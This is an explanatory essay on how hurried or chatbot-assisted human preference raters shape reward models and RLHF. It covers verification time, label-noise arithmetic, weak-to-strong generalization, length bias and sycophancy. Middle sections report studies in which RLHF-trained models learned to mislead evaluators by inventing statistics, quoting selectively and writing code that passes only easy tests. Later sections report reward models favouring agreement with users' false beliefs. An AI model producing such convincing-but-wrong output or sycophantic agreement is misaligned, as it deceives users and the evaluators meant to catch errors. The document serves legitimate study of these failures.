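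There is no good count of how many preference raters use AI to do their tasks. Benja (2026), in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* ("People hired to train AI admit they are using AI"), reports on a New Scientist investigation that found many paid trainers doing so with chatbots, but gives no rate. The best recent numbers come from academic crowdsourcing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers generated by a language model. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years of experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155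 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Raters have more work to hand to a chatbot when they write answers than when they compare them, so these figures may overstate how often preference raters use one. But a rater can still save several minutes of reading by pasting two long answers into a chatbot and asking which is better, and reviewers can't recognise a chatbot's writing style from the choice alone. The required sentence of justification gives them some evidence, although a chatbot can write that too.

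Detection of AI-generated answers relies on weak signals. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed such answers, 28 mentioned an AI-like style and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion. During the Bulba Experts programme, Scale AI's supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, a program marketed as a detector of AI-generated text. By 2026, instructions for reviewers on the OpenAI projects prohibited such programs as unreliable and told reviewers to judge the overall pattern. They also told reviewers not to explain to raters why they suspected AI use, because raters would then hide it better. This is sensible for catching cheats, but it gives wrongly accused raters little to respond to.

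Chatbots' judgments were worse than people's in mid-2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that a language model working alone matched human-verified labels 75% of the time in one set of results and 63% in another, while people without such tools matched them 81% and 76% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, so that gap may have closed. Even so, a developer that pays for human judgments and receives a chatbot's could have generated them itself, and raters who consult the same chatbot all copy the same mistakes.

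Agreement checks are unlikely to expose raters who secretly use chatbots. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, people and language models judged responses to the same 300 prompts. The people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and the language models more than 90%. By that measure, raters who passed every comparison to a chatbot would look more reliable than raters who did the work themselves.

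## What a rater can verify in a few minutes

Some properties of an answer are obvious immediately, while others take longer to check than most raters have for the whole task. A rater can tell a friendly answer from a curt one about as well in a hurry as with an hour to spare, but can't tell a real court case from an invented one without knowing the case or searching for it.

### The cost of checking

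The table sorts common properties by how much work they take to check. The times are rough estimates for one answer of a few hundred words.

| Property | What the rater has to do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, tone, fluency, refusal to answer | Look at the answer | Seconds |
| Following the instructions, staying on topic, not contradicting itself | Read the prompt and the whole answer closely | 2 to 5 minutes |
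| Correct facts and genuine citations | Find and read a source for each claim | A minute or more per claim |
| Working code | Run it on difficult inputs as well as easy ones | 10 minutes or more |
| A sound argument about a long document | Read the document | About 15 minutes for 3,700 words |

A fact can be easier to check than a formatting rule. A football fan knows who won Euro 2024 without looking it up, but nobody can tell at a glance whether a response is exactly 300 words long.

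Raters agree more about properties that are easy to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in texts such as news summaries and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Their agreement was 0.94 on whether a text refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes the difference to effort, since a refusal is easy to see and a factual error takes work to find. Some of the difference may also come from judgment, because people can disagree about whether a half-true sentence counts as an error.

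A task with known answers is more informative because it measures accuracy as well as agreement. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, but the researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as two confused digits, 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, and 31% of figures that broke the accounting rules. Only 21% recognised that the figure for one other table was correct, which required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

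The table and the basic rules were on the same screen as the figure, so participants did not have to search for a source. The accounting errors were hard to catch because participants had to understand the rules, and they averaged only about 55 seconds per table. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy. This suggests that they lacked knowledge more than effort, although the bonus was only £0.75.

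How long a citation takes to check depends on what the rater wants to know. A rater can see at once that an answer has footnotes, but has to search for each cited work to find out whether it exists, and read it to find out whether it supports the claim. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that only checking can distinguish an answer that is well sourced from one that just looks it, and that preference pipelines skip this time-consuming step. This fits Anthropic's early raters, who often preferred replies with dead links, but not the contractors for OpenAI's *WebGPT*, who did check references.

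### Confident wording

A rater who doesn't check a claim still forms an impression of whether it is true, and the wording affects that impression. Hosking and colleagues tested this by instructing several models, in a hidden part of the prompt, to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers then marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 examples themselves.

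Overall, the crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in normally worded ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked the sample knowing what they expected to find, which weakens the comparison a little. The models are long out of date, but the effect probably depends more on the readers than on the models.

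Assertive answers also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This figure alone doesn't prove that raters reward confidence, since good answers may sound more confident.

As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Once they had decided that an answer was bad, they seem to have assumed that its facts were wrong too.

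In the same study, refusals lowered an answer's overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded much. The difference may also be statistical, because crowdworkers marked factual errors less consistently than refusals, and noisy measurement makes an effect look smaller than it is.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

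The main experiment on time-limited evaluation tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of two small language models before and after RLHF. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, with two possible answers, one correct and the other the most tempting wrong answer. It chose one and argued for it. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on screen. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,700 words, so evaluators could read only about a fifth of one in that time and had to look for the relevant part.

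In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write their own tests and run the program on them. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

The evaluators were better prepared than many commercial raters. The 35 readers, hired through Upwork, were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience. The researchers started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and, after a training phase, dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model.

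They were also paid more for correct judgments, whereas an ordinary piece rate pays the same for correct and incorrect ones. A reader earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for any other. At three minutes per question, a reader who was always right would earn $60 an hour, twice as much as one who was always wrong. A programmer earned $9 for a correct judgment made with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one.

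Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit when they assessed similar arguments. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, sometimes after only about a minute.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This rule imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Passing the two easiest tests predicted evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49, and almost as well as a second evaluator's verdict on the same program,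 which had a correlation of 0.63.

After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved their output more often. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two reading runs and by 14.3 points for programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments without a time limit | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
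| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the two versions are compared on the same questions. "Not sure" counted as a rejection, so evaluators believed each wrong answer they accepted. In the first reading run, their verdicts after RLHF were less accurate than coin flips.

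Evaluators put about as much effort into checking the trained model's output as the earlier version's. Readers used the full three minutes for both. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Still, more than 70% of readers and nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's output.

An evaluator's approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and evaluators accept 80% of the correct ones. If they also accept 46.7% of the wrong ones, as in the second reading run before RLHF, then 63% of the approved answers are correct. If they accept 70.2% of the wrong ones, only 53% are, barely more than the 50% the developer would get without evaluators.

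### How wrong answers got through

In the reading task, the model's errors were often easy to spot before RLHF. Its argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or rely on a quotation unrelated to the question. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its evidence was more convincing, though often still false. In one case it invented statistics about open-access publishing to support a wrong answer, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

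An evaluator could in principle expose an invented quotation by checking the passage for it. Selective quotation is harder to detect because the quoted words do appear in the passage. To see that they mislead, the evaluator has to read the surrounding text and perhaps a later page that contradicts them.

Before RLHF, the model's incorrect programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the one from after RLHF passed only 26.8%, yet only the later program passed all of the evaluator's tests.

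Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit human-written tests. But the model never saw the evaluators' tests during training, and a simpler explanation seems sufficient. Training rewarded the model for handling easy inputs, and evaluators also tried easy inputs, so it had little incentive to handle difficult ones.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read because they had fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who might have found a mistake by following the logic had to rely on tests instead. The programs contained fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. An evaluator who found none of these had to use the remaining minutes to come up with a test that would reveal a mistake.

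As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So the problem came mainly from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself. An automatic detector that examined the models' internal activity did little better than chance on these programs, although it had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

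### A reward model that never saw the passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports two serious faults in this experiment's reading task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on the experiment, and found the faults when they ran its code. One was that the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. Their scores therefore could not depend on whether an argument matched the passage, and could reflect little except how convincing it sounded.

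During training, the language model received fewer than 500 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length, because the code cut off the rest. According to a check with GPT-4o, this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. In the reruns, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with full passages for both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the text.

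Wen and colleagues said the limited information was intentional, because evaluators in real projects also work with limited information. This is partly right, since a rater who has no time to open a source judges the argument alone, as these reward models did. But the paper does not mention that the reward models lacked the passage. Real raters also usually know something about the subject or check at least a little, so the reading task is closer to an extreme case in which nobody checks anything than to ordinary RLHF.

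The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the human evaluations. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original paper greatly overstates the effect.

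Their critique is convincing about how misleading ordinary RLHF makes a model, but it doesn't change how evaluators judged the answers they saw. Even before the model went through RLHF, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers about the passages and 30% of the wrong programs, although they had the evidence on screen and earned more for correct verdicts. These pre-RLHF error rates are the experiment's best evidence about what people can verify in a few minutes.

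They still do not measure the effect of the time limit, because no group had more time. With 15 minutes, the readers might have caught most of the wrong answers or accepted nearly as many.

The two reading runs provide very little evidence about what happens when raters have the time and the means to find the truth. One reward model learned from judgments made without a time limit and the other from quick votes, and both runs raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about 24 points. This does not show that slower labels are no help, because even the judges with unlimited time had not seen the full passage, and neither reward model could have checked an argument against it.

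Other differences also make it hard to apply the percentages to commercial work. Both models had about seven billion parameters and date from 2023. The evaluators judged one answer at a time and considered only whether it was correct. A commercial rater compares two answers, often has to find the evidence, and can prefer a wrong answer for its other qualities. But comparing two answers can be easier than judging one, because where the answers disagree, the rater can see which claim to check.

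### Whether slower ratings are better

If three minutes is too short, raters who take longer should make fewer mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* gives mixed evidence for this. In the raw data, participants' total time barely correlated with their accuracy (below 0.04), and they spent an average of 55 seconds both on tables they judged correctly and on tables they got wrong.

Time was linked to accuracy only when the researchers divided participants into four groups by time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitude to AI and the version of the task. In that analysis, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer of the planted errors. They also changed more figures that were already right, perhaps because people who look at something for longer start to see problems that aren't there.

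The time a rater takes has proved a poor guide to how clear a choice is in preference comparisons. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use rating times to teach a reward model how strong each preference was, because psychologists had found that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Their data came from MultiPref, a collection of more than 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people.

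A reward model that used rating times scored 47.2% on a standard benchmark, about the same as one that used random numbers instead (47.7%) and worse than an ordinary reward model (52.6%). A version that used agreement among the four raters scored highest, at 55.6%. Rating time correlated with the length of the texts (0.47) but hardly at all with how strongly the four raters agreed (−0.05), so a rater's quick decision was almost no help in predicting whether the others would make the same choice.

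Grouping the pairs by length hardly improved the results, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that raters may skim or skip parts of long texts. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.47 between text length and time spent, because time can rise with length without rising in proportion to it. A rater who spends three minutes on 500 words and four minutes on 1,500 has almost certainly skimmed the longer text.

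The researchers also suspect that some of the fastest raters gave poor labels. The recorded times are hard to interpret anyway, because they include time spent separately rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and writing justifications. Agreement among the four raters also does not mean they were right.

Hard pairs take longer and produce more mistakes, so slow ratings can be less accurate on average even if extra time always helps. Even a strong correlation between time and accuracy therefore would not show that a longer time limit improves labels. In an invented example, raters judge 100 easy pairs and 100 hard ones. They finish most of the easy pairs in two minutes and spend four minutes on most of the hard ones.

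| Pairs | Judged in 2 minutes | Judged in 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 19 of 20 correct (95%) |
| Hard | 11 of 20 correct (55%) | 52 of 80 correct (65%) |
| All | 83 of 100 correct (83%) | 71 of 100 correct (71%) |

Taking four minutes improves accuracy on both easy and hard pairs, but the slower ratings are 12 points less accurate overall. *Bias in the Loop* shows a hint of this pattern. If we leave out the two tables that most participants got wrong, participants were slightly less accurate on the tables where they spent more time.

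The bias can also run the other way. People who care about the task may work slowly and accurately for that reason, and a longer limit would then do little for those who don't. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and may also have spent longer looking for them. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but more than half of the participants had not taken the survey that measured their attitude.

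The participants in these studies also largely chose their own pace. If a vendor extended a timer from five minutes to ten, some raters would use the extra time to check a source, some would read the same text more slowly, and some would submit at the same moment as before. Records of how long people chose to spend cannot show how many raters would respond in each way.

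## What a reward model learns from hurried labels

Some raters label answers without checking them, whatever time limit the vendor sets. The effect on a reward model depends on whether those raters guess or make the same mistake as one another.

### Raters who guess

Liu and colleagues treat a rater as someone who either judges a pair carefully or flips a coin. Suppose careful raters would choose answer A 80% of the time, but only 60% of labels are careful. The share of labels for A is then

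0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

If raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time when they label carefully, but 40% of labels are random, A is chosen in 68% of the labels. In general, if e is the fraction of careful labels and p is the true preference for A, the observed share is 0.5 + e(p − 0.5). A therefore remains the majority choice as long as some labels are careful.

The reward model learns the right order but a smaller score gap. An 80% share corresponds to a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and a 68% share to a gap of 0.75.

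A smaller lead also takes more labels to establish. If raters had no preference, A's share in a sample of 25 labels would typically land about ten points from 50%, so a 30-point lead is three times the typical variation. An 18-point lead is three times the typical variation only in a sample of about 69 labels, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same certainty, or 1/e² times as many in general. If raters made only random errors, hurrying them could save money, provided a hurried label cost less than 36% as much as a careful one.

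Random labels shrink large score gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. When 40% of labels are random, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, however bad the alternative is. If careful raters choose an answer 95% of the time, it gets 77% of the labels, and its score advantage falls by almost 60%, from 2.94 to 1.21. If they choose it 60% of the time, the advantage shrinks by about 40%. Random carelessness therefore weakens a reward model's penalties most for blatant mistakes.

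### Raters who make the same mistake

Now suppose that raters who skip the checks choose the answer that sounds better. Answer A is correct, and answer B is wrong but more confident. Raters who check choose A 90% of the time, and raters who don't check choose it 30% of the time. If c is the share who check, A's share of the labels is

0.9c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.6c

A, the correct answer, wins most comparisons only if more than a third of raters check the answers. If a quarter of them check, A wins 45% of comparisons, and the reward model that best fits the labels scores the wrong answer 0.20 higher than A.

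When annotators are more likely to pick the wrong answer than the correct one, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 11 labels, the majority would favour the correct answer 37% of the time by luck. With 101 labels the chance is about 16%, and with 1,001 it is below 0.1%.

The share of raters who have to check depends on how misleading the wrong answer looks. The table assumes that raters who check choose the correct answer 90% of the time.

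| How often raters who don't check choose the correct answer | Share of raters who must check for it to win |
|---|---|
| 50% | Any share above zero |
| 45% | More than 11% |
| 40% | More than 20% |
| 30% | More than 33% |
| 20% | More than 43% |
| 10% | More than 50% |

If the wrong answer is only slightly more attractive to hurried raters, a few careful raters are enough to correct the rest. Neither the strength of that attraction nor the share of careful raters is publicly known for commercial annotation, and both surely vary from one pair of answers to the next.

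Averaging raters' labels can make a reward model more accurate than any of the raters, but it doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Suppose equally careful raters each judge the same 100 pairs. The better answer gets 68% of the labels on 80 of the pairs and 45% on the other 20, which are more difficult, so each rater is right on about 63 pairs. A reward model that fits a large number of these labels ranks the 80 pairs correctly but gets all 20 difficult pairs wrong, while a typical rater gets 11 of those wrong.

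New labels from the same raters would not expose these errors, for the same reason that OpenAI's test on held-out contractors could not. To find them, the developer would need to compare the reward model's scores with answers that someone had checked.

### Measured effects of wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how quickly training results worsen as wrong labels become more common. They put the share of wrong labels in typical preference data at 20% to 40%, and cite 19% to 37% for crowd workers on one set of questions. A label counts as wrong if it disagrees with a reference, such as an expert's choice, so some wrong labels reflect legitimate differences of opinion. The rates also don't show whether errors were random or shared among raters.

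To control the error rate, the researchers treated a large reward model's choice in every pair as correct and then corrupted some of the choices. They trained a small language model directly on the resulting pairs, once for summarising Reddit posts and once for dialogue. They then used the large reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model it started from.

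When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time. At 50%, where labels contain no information, the model did worse than before training.

The arithmetic of random error helps explain why the damage accelerates. An annotator who guesses on a clear pair is wrong half the time, so a 20% error rate corresponds to guessing on 40% of pairs. A developer then needs 2.8 times as many labels as with error-free data. The factor is about 6 when 30% of labels are wrong, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. Gao and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed, so each step towards 50% removed a larger share of the labels' remaining value.

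The experiments tested three kinds of error: random flips, flips that were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and random noise in the scores behind each choice. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. But none of them systematically favours long or confident answers, so this result does not extend to errors that raters share.

Removing doubtful pairs helped with the two kinds of error that were more common on close pairs, even when it meant discarding over half the data, but it didn't help with purely random flips. The researchers identified doubtful pairs with the same large reward model that defined the right answers, and no developer has such a model. If most raters in a real project were misled by the same kind of answer, the developer's own reward model could be quite confident about those pairs, and the filtering would then keep them.

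The experiment used simulated errors and a language model with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The exact percentages may differ with real errors and larger models, but the reason for the acceleration does not depend on the model's size.

### Whether the model can learn what raters missed

Both derivations treat each pair separately, whereas a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to others. If some raters check some claims, the model might learn that raters choose correct answers, and then score the correct answer higher even in pairs that nobody checked. It starts out as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so it may already be able to distinguish true answers from false ones, and the labels would only have to teach it to score the true ones higher.

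In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small "teacher" model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger "student" model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the student with the teacher and with a large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the large model trained on correct labels scores 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

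The students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that reinforced its confidence in its own predictions. But on OpenAI's data for ChatGPT reward models, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, a student that recovered 10% would score 62%.

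The structure of the errors mattered as well as their number. In one test on science questions, the researchers gave students labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Students easily outperformed labels with random errors, but barely improved on the teacher when they could reproduce its errors exactly. In an extreme version, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every question so that the student could copy it, and recovery fell from around 20% to almost zero.

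A reward model can probably learn hurried raters' preference for length and confident wording easily, because it can detect both without knowing anything about the subject. It may also predict their choices better by learning that correct answers win when they are short and confident answers win when they are long than by judging correctness alone. Training rewards the model for predicting those choices, even though the developer wanted something else.

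The more hopeful view has some support, since larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for large models to imitate than a small model's errors, because large models learn from so much human writing.

In one experiment, researchers trained models only on easy examples with correct labels, which resembles a project where raters check whatever is quick to check. On chess puzzles, this improved the average score but left performance on hard puzzles about the same as before training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well. Whether correctness carries over from easy pairs to difficult ones seems to depend on the subject.

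Later work provides better evidence that language models already contain useful judgments of truth. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), models trained on labels they had generated themselves matched models trained on correct labels, and beat models trained on crowdsourced ones, on tests of mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers also used a reward model trained without human labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, although it was weaker at mathematics and coding. These results show that models can make such judgments, but not that training on misleading human labels would elicit them.

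Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how nine copies of Claude worked on improving the 2023 method in 2026. The test used chat preference data, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and Claude reached 97% after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain did not carry over to a production model. Small models can therefore recover far more of the gap on preference data than the 10% from 2023, but this may not hold for commercial reward models.

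Other follow-ups found conditions under which students fail. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that a student often did worse than its teachers when the test examples differed from the training examples. Reward models regularly have to score such unfamiliar examples during a chatbot's training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses that a developer needs to find out whether the strong model knows the right answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is identifying which of the teacher's labels are correct, and notes that confidently wrong labels can derail training when conditions change.

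*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three earlier explanations for why a student can outperform its teacher: the student has more capacity, the developer restrains its training more strongly, or training stops before the student has absorbed all the teacher's errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove for a simple class of linear models that a student inherits the part of an error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

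Li and Cai also show that disagreement between teachers reveals how their errors differ but not what error they share. They construct two situations where the best decision about whom to trust is opposite, even though the unlabelled data and the teachers' labels are the same. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that if the original training data and the teacher's labels are both biased, mixing them generally cannot recover the truth.

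In Li and Cai's models, some verified labels can resolve the remaining differences between teachers. The number required depends on how many differences remain, not on the size of the student. These models are much simpler than a commercial reward model, so a developer can't use this result to work out how many pairs to check. But it suggests that a modest sample of fact-checked pairs could be more useful than a much larger number of additional hurried labels.

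### Length and agreement in preference data

A preference for longer answers is the best documented of the preferences a reward model can pick up without learning anything about correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count by Singhal and colleagues in which the longer answer won 56% to 63% of comparisons across open preference datasets. The scores given by reward models trained on such data correlated strongly with length.

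A mild tendency in the labels can become a strict rule in a reward model. If annotators prefer the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else distinguishes the two, the best-fitting score gap is only 0.41, but the longer answer gets the higher score in every such pair.

Raters are sometimes right to prefer a longer answer, since it may contain something the user needs. Counting how often they choose the longer answer doesn't show whether they wanted more detail or used length as a shortcut.

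Agreement with the user is easier to classify as an error, at least when the user is wrong. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's preference data and found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, add that this held after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

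Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer an agreeable answer because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's false belief. They expect shared false beliefs to be the worst problem when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as Meta's and Anthropic's raters did. Raters could discover the mistake by looking up the claim, but those without time to check would tend to choose the answer that confirmed their belief. This effect of time is still a conjecture, as none of these studies varied the time limit.

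### When style favours the wrong answer

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether reward models prefer substance to style. Its 1,327 prompts cover general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one, which often contains only a subtle error. Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting.

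In the easy comparisons, the better answer also has the more elaborate style. In the normal ones, both answers have the same style. In the hard ones, the worse answer is longer or better formatted. A reward model that chose at random would score 50% on all three.

In one example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. It gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy in which one changed word made it wrong. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

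The table shows several models from the original test. Its last two rows come from the 2026 experiment by Wang, Donoway and Murfet.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
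| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024 but scored below 50% on hard comparisons, as did 12 others in the top 20. Skywork's scores on these comparisons fell to about 28% in mathematics and 31% in code, where it rated a formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one more than two-thirds of the time. SOLAR had a mild preference in the opposite direction.

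In the hard general-knowledge comparisons, the short answers average 40 tokens and the long ones at least 350. A sensible rater might prefer a detailed answer with one small error to a single correct sentence, and NVIDIA's instructions to raters would sometimes allow that. But detail doesn't justify preferring a mathematics answer with the wrong result or a program that fails its tests, and the Skywork model did worst on mathematics and code.

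These scores can't be attributed to hurried annotators, because many of the models learned partly from labels produced by other language models. Two popular training datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, rely on labels from GPT-4. A language model has no time limit on its labeling, but its labels can still favor long answers, and a reward model trained on them can learn that bias.

Liu, Yao and colleagues also compared reward models trained on different datasets. The model trained on Anthropic's crowdworker data averaged 60.1% across all comparisons. The figure was 56.9% for data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 54.1% for Nectar, the only dataset labelled by machine, and 52.2% for votes from Chatbot Arena. Anthropic's data scored highest although much of it came from workers paid by the task, so the ranking doesn't support a simple link between haste and a preference for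 style.

Newer models are more resistant. Wang, Donoway and Murfet say Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, resists the influence of length and formatting better than other models of its size. They tried a method that needs fewer resources, reweighting the pairs in an existing dataset. They estimated how each pair affected the reward model's performance on *RM-Bench* and gave more weight to pairs that improved the hard comparisons at the expense of the easy ones.

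This method raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 14.2 points without any new labels. But accuracy fell by 14.0 points on easy comparisons and by 1.5 points on normal ones, where style gives no clue. The model relied less on style but did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Finding the weights also required a benchmark with verified answers, so answers still have to be checked.

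### Why training enlarges a small error

Once a developer trains a chatbot against a reward model, even a slight preference for the wrong kind of answer can have a large effect. In the standard theory of RLHF, the probability of an answer after ideal training is proportional to

probability before training × exp(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the developer optimises. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model means a small β. Because the score is in the exponent, optimising multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(β × the difference in their scores).

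In the example where a quarter of raters check, the confident wrong answer scores 0.20 higher than the correct one. Suppose the chatbot initially gives the two answers equally often.

| β | Share of wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no optimisation) | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

Raters chose the wrong answer 55% of the time. The chatbot gives that answer equally often at β = 1, but 88% of the time at β = 10.

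Developers can also sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny gap can change which answer is kept. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong but always score slightly above the correct ones, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is wrong 81% of the time. In practice, the scores of wrong and correct answers overlap much more, so the effect is weaker.

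Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct information, then scored them all with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. On these questions, when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, it agreed with the user more often as the number of samples grew. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made the answers more truthful.

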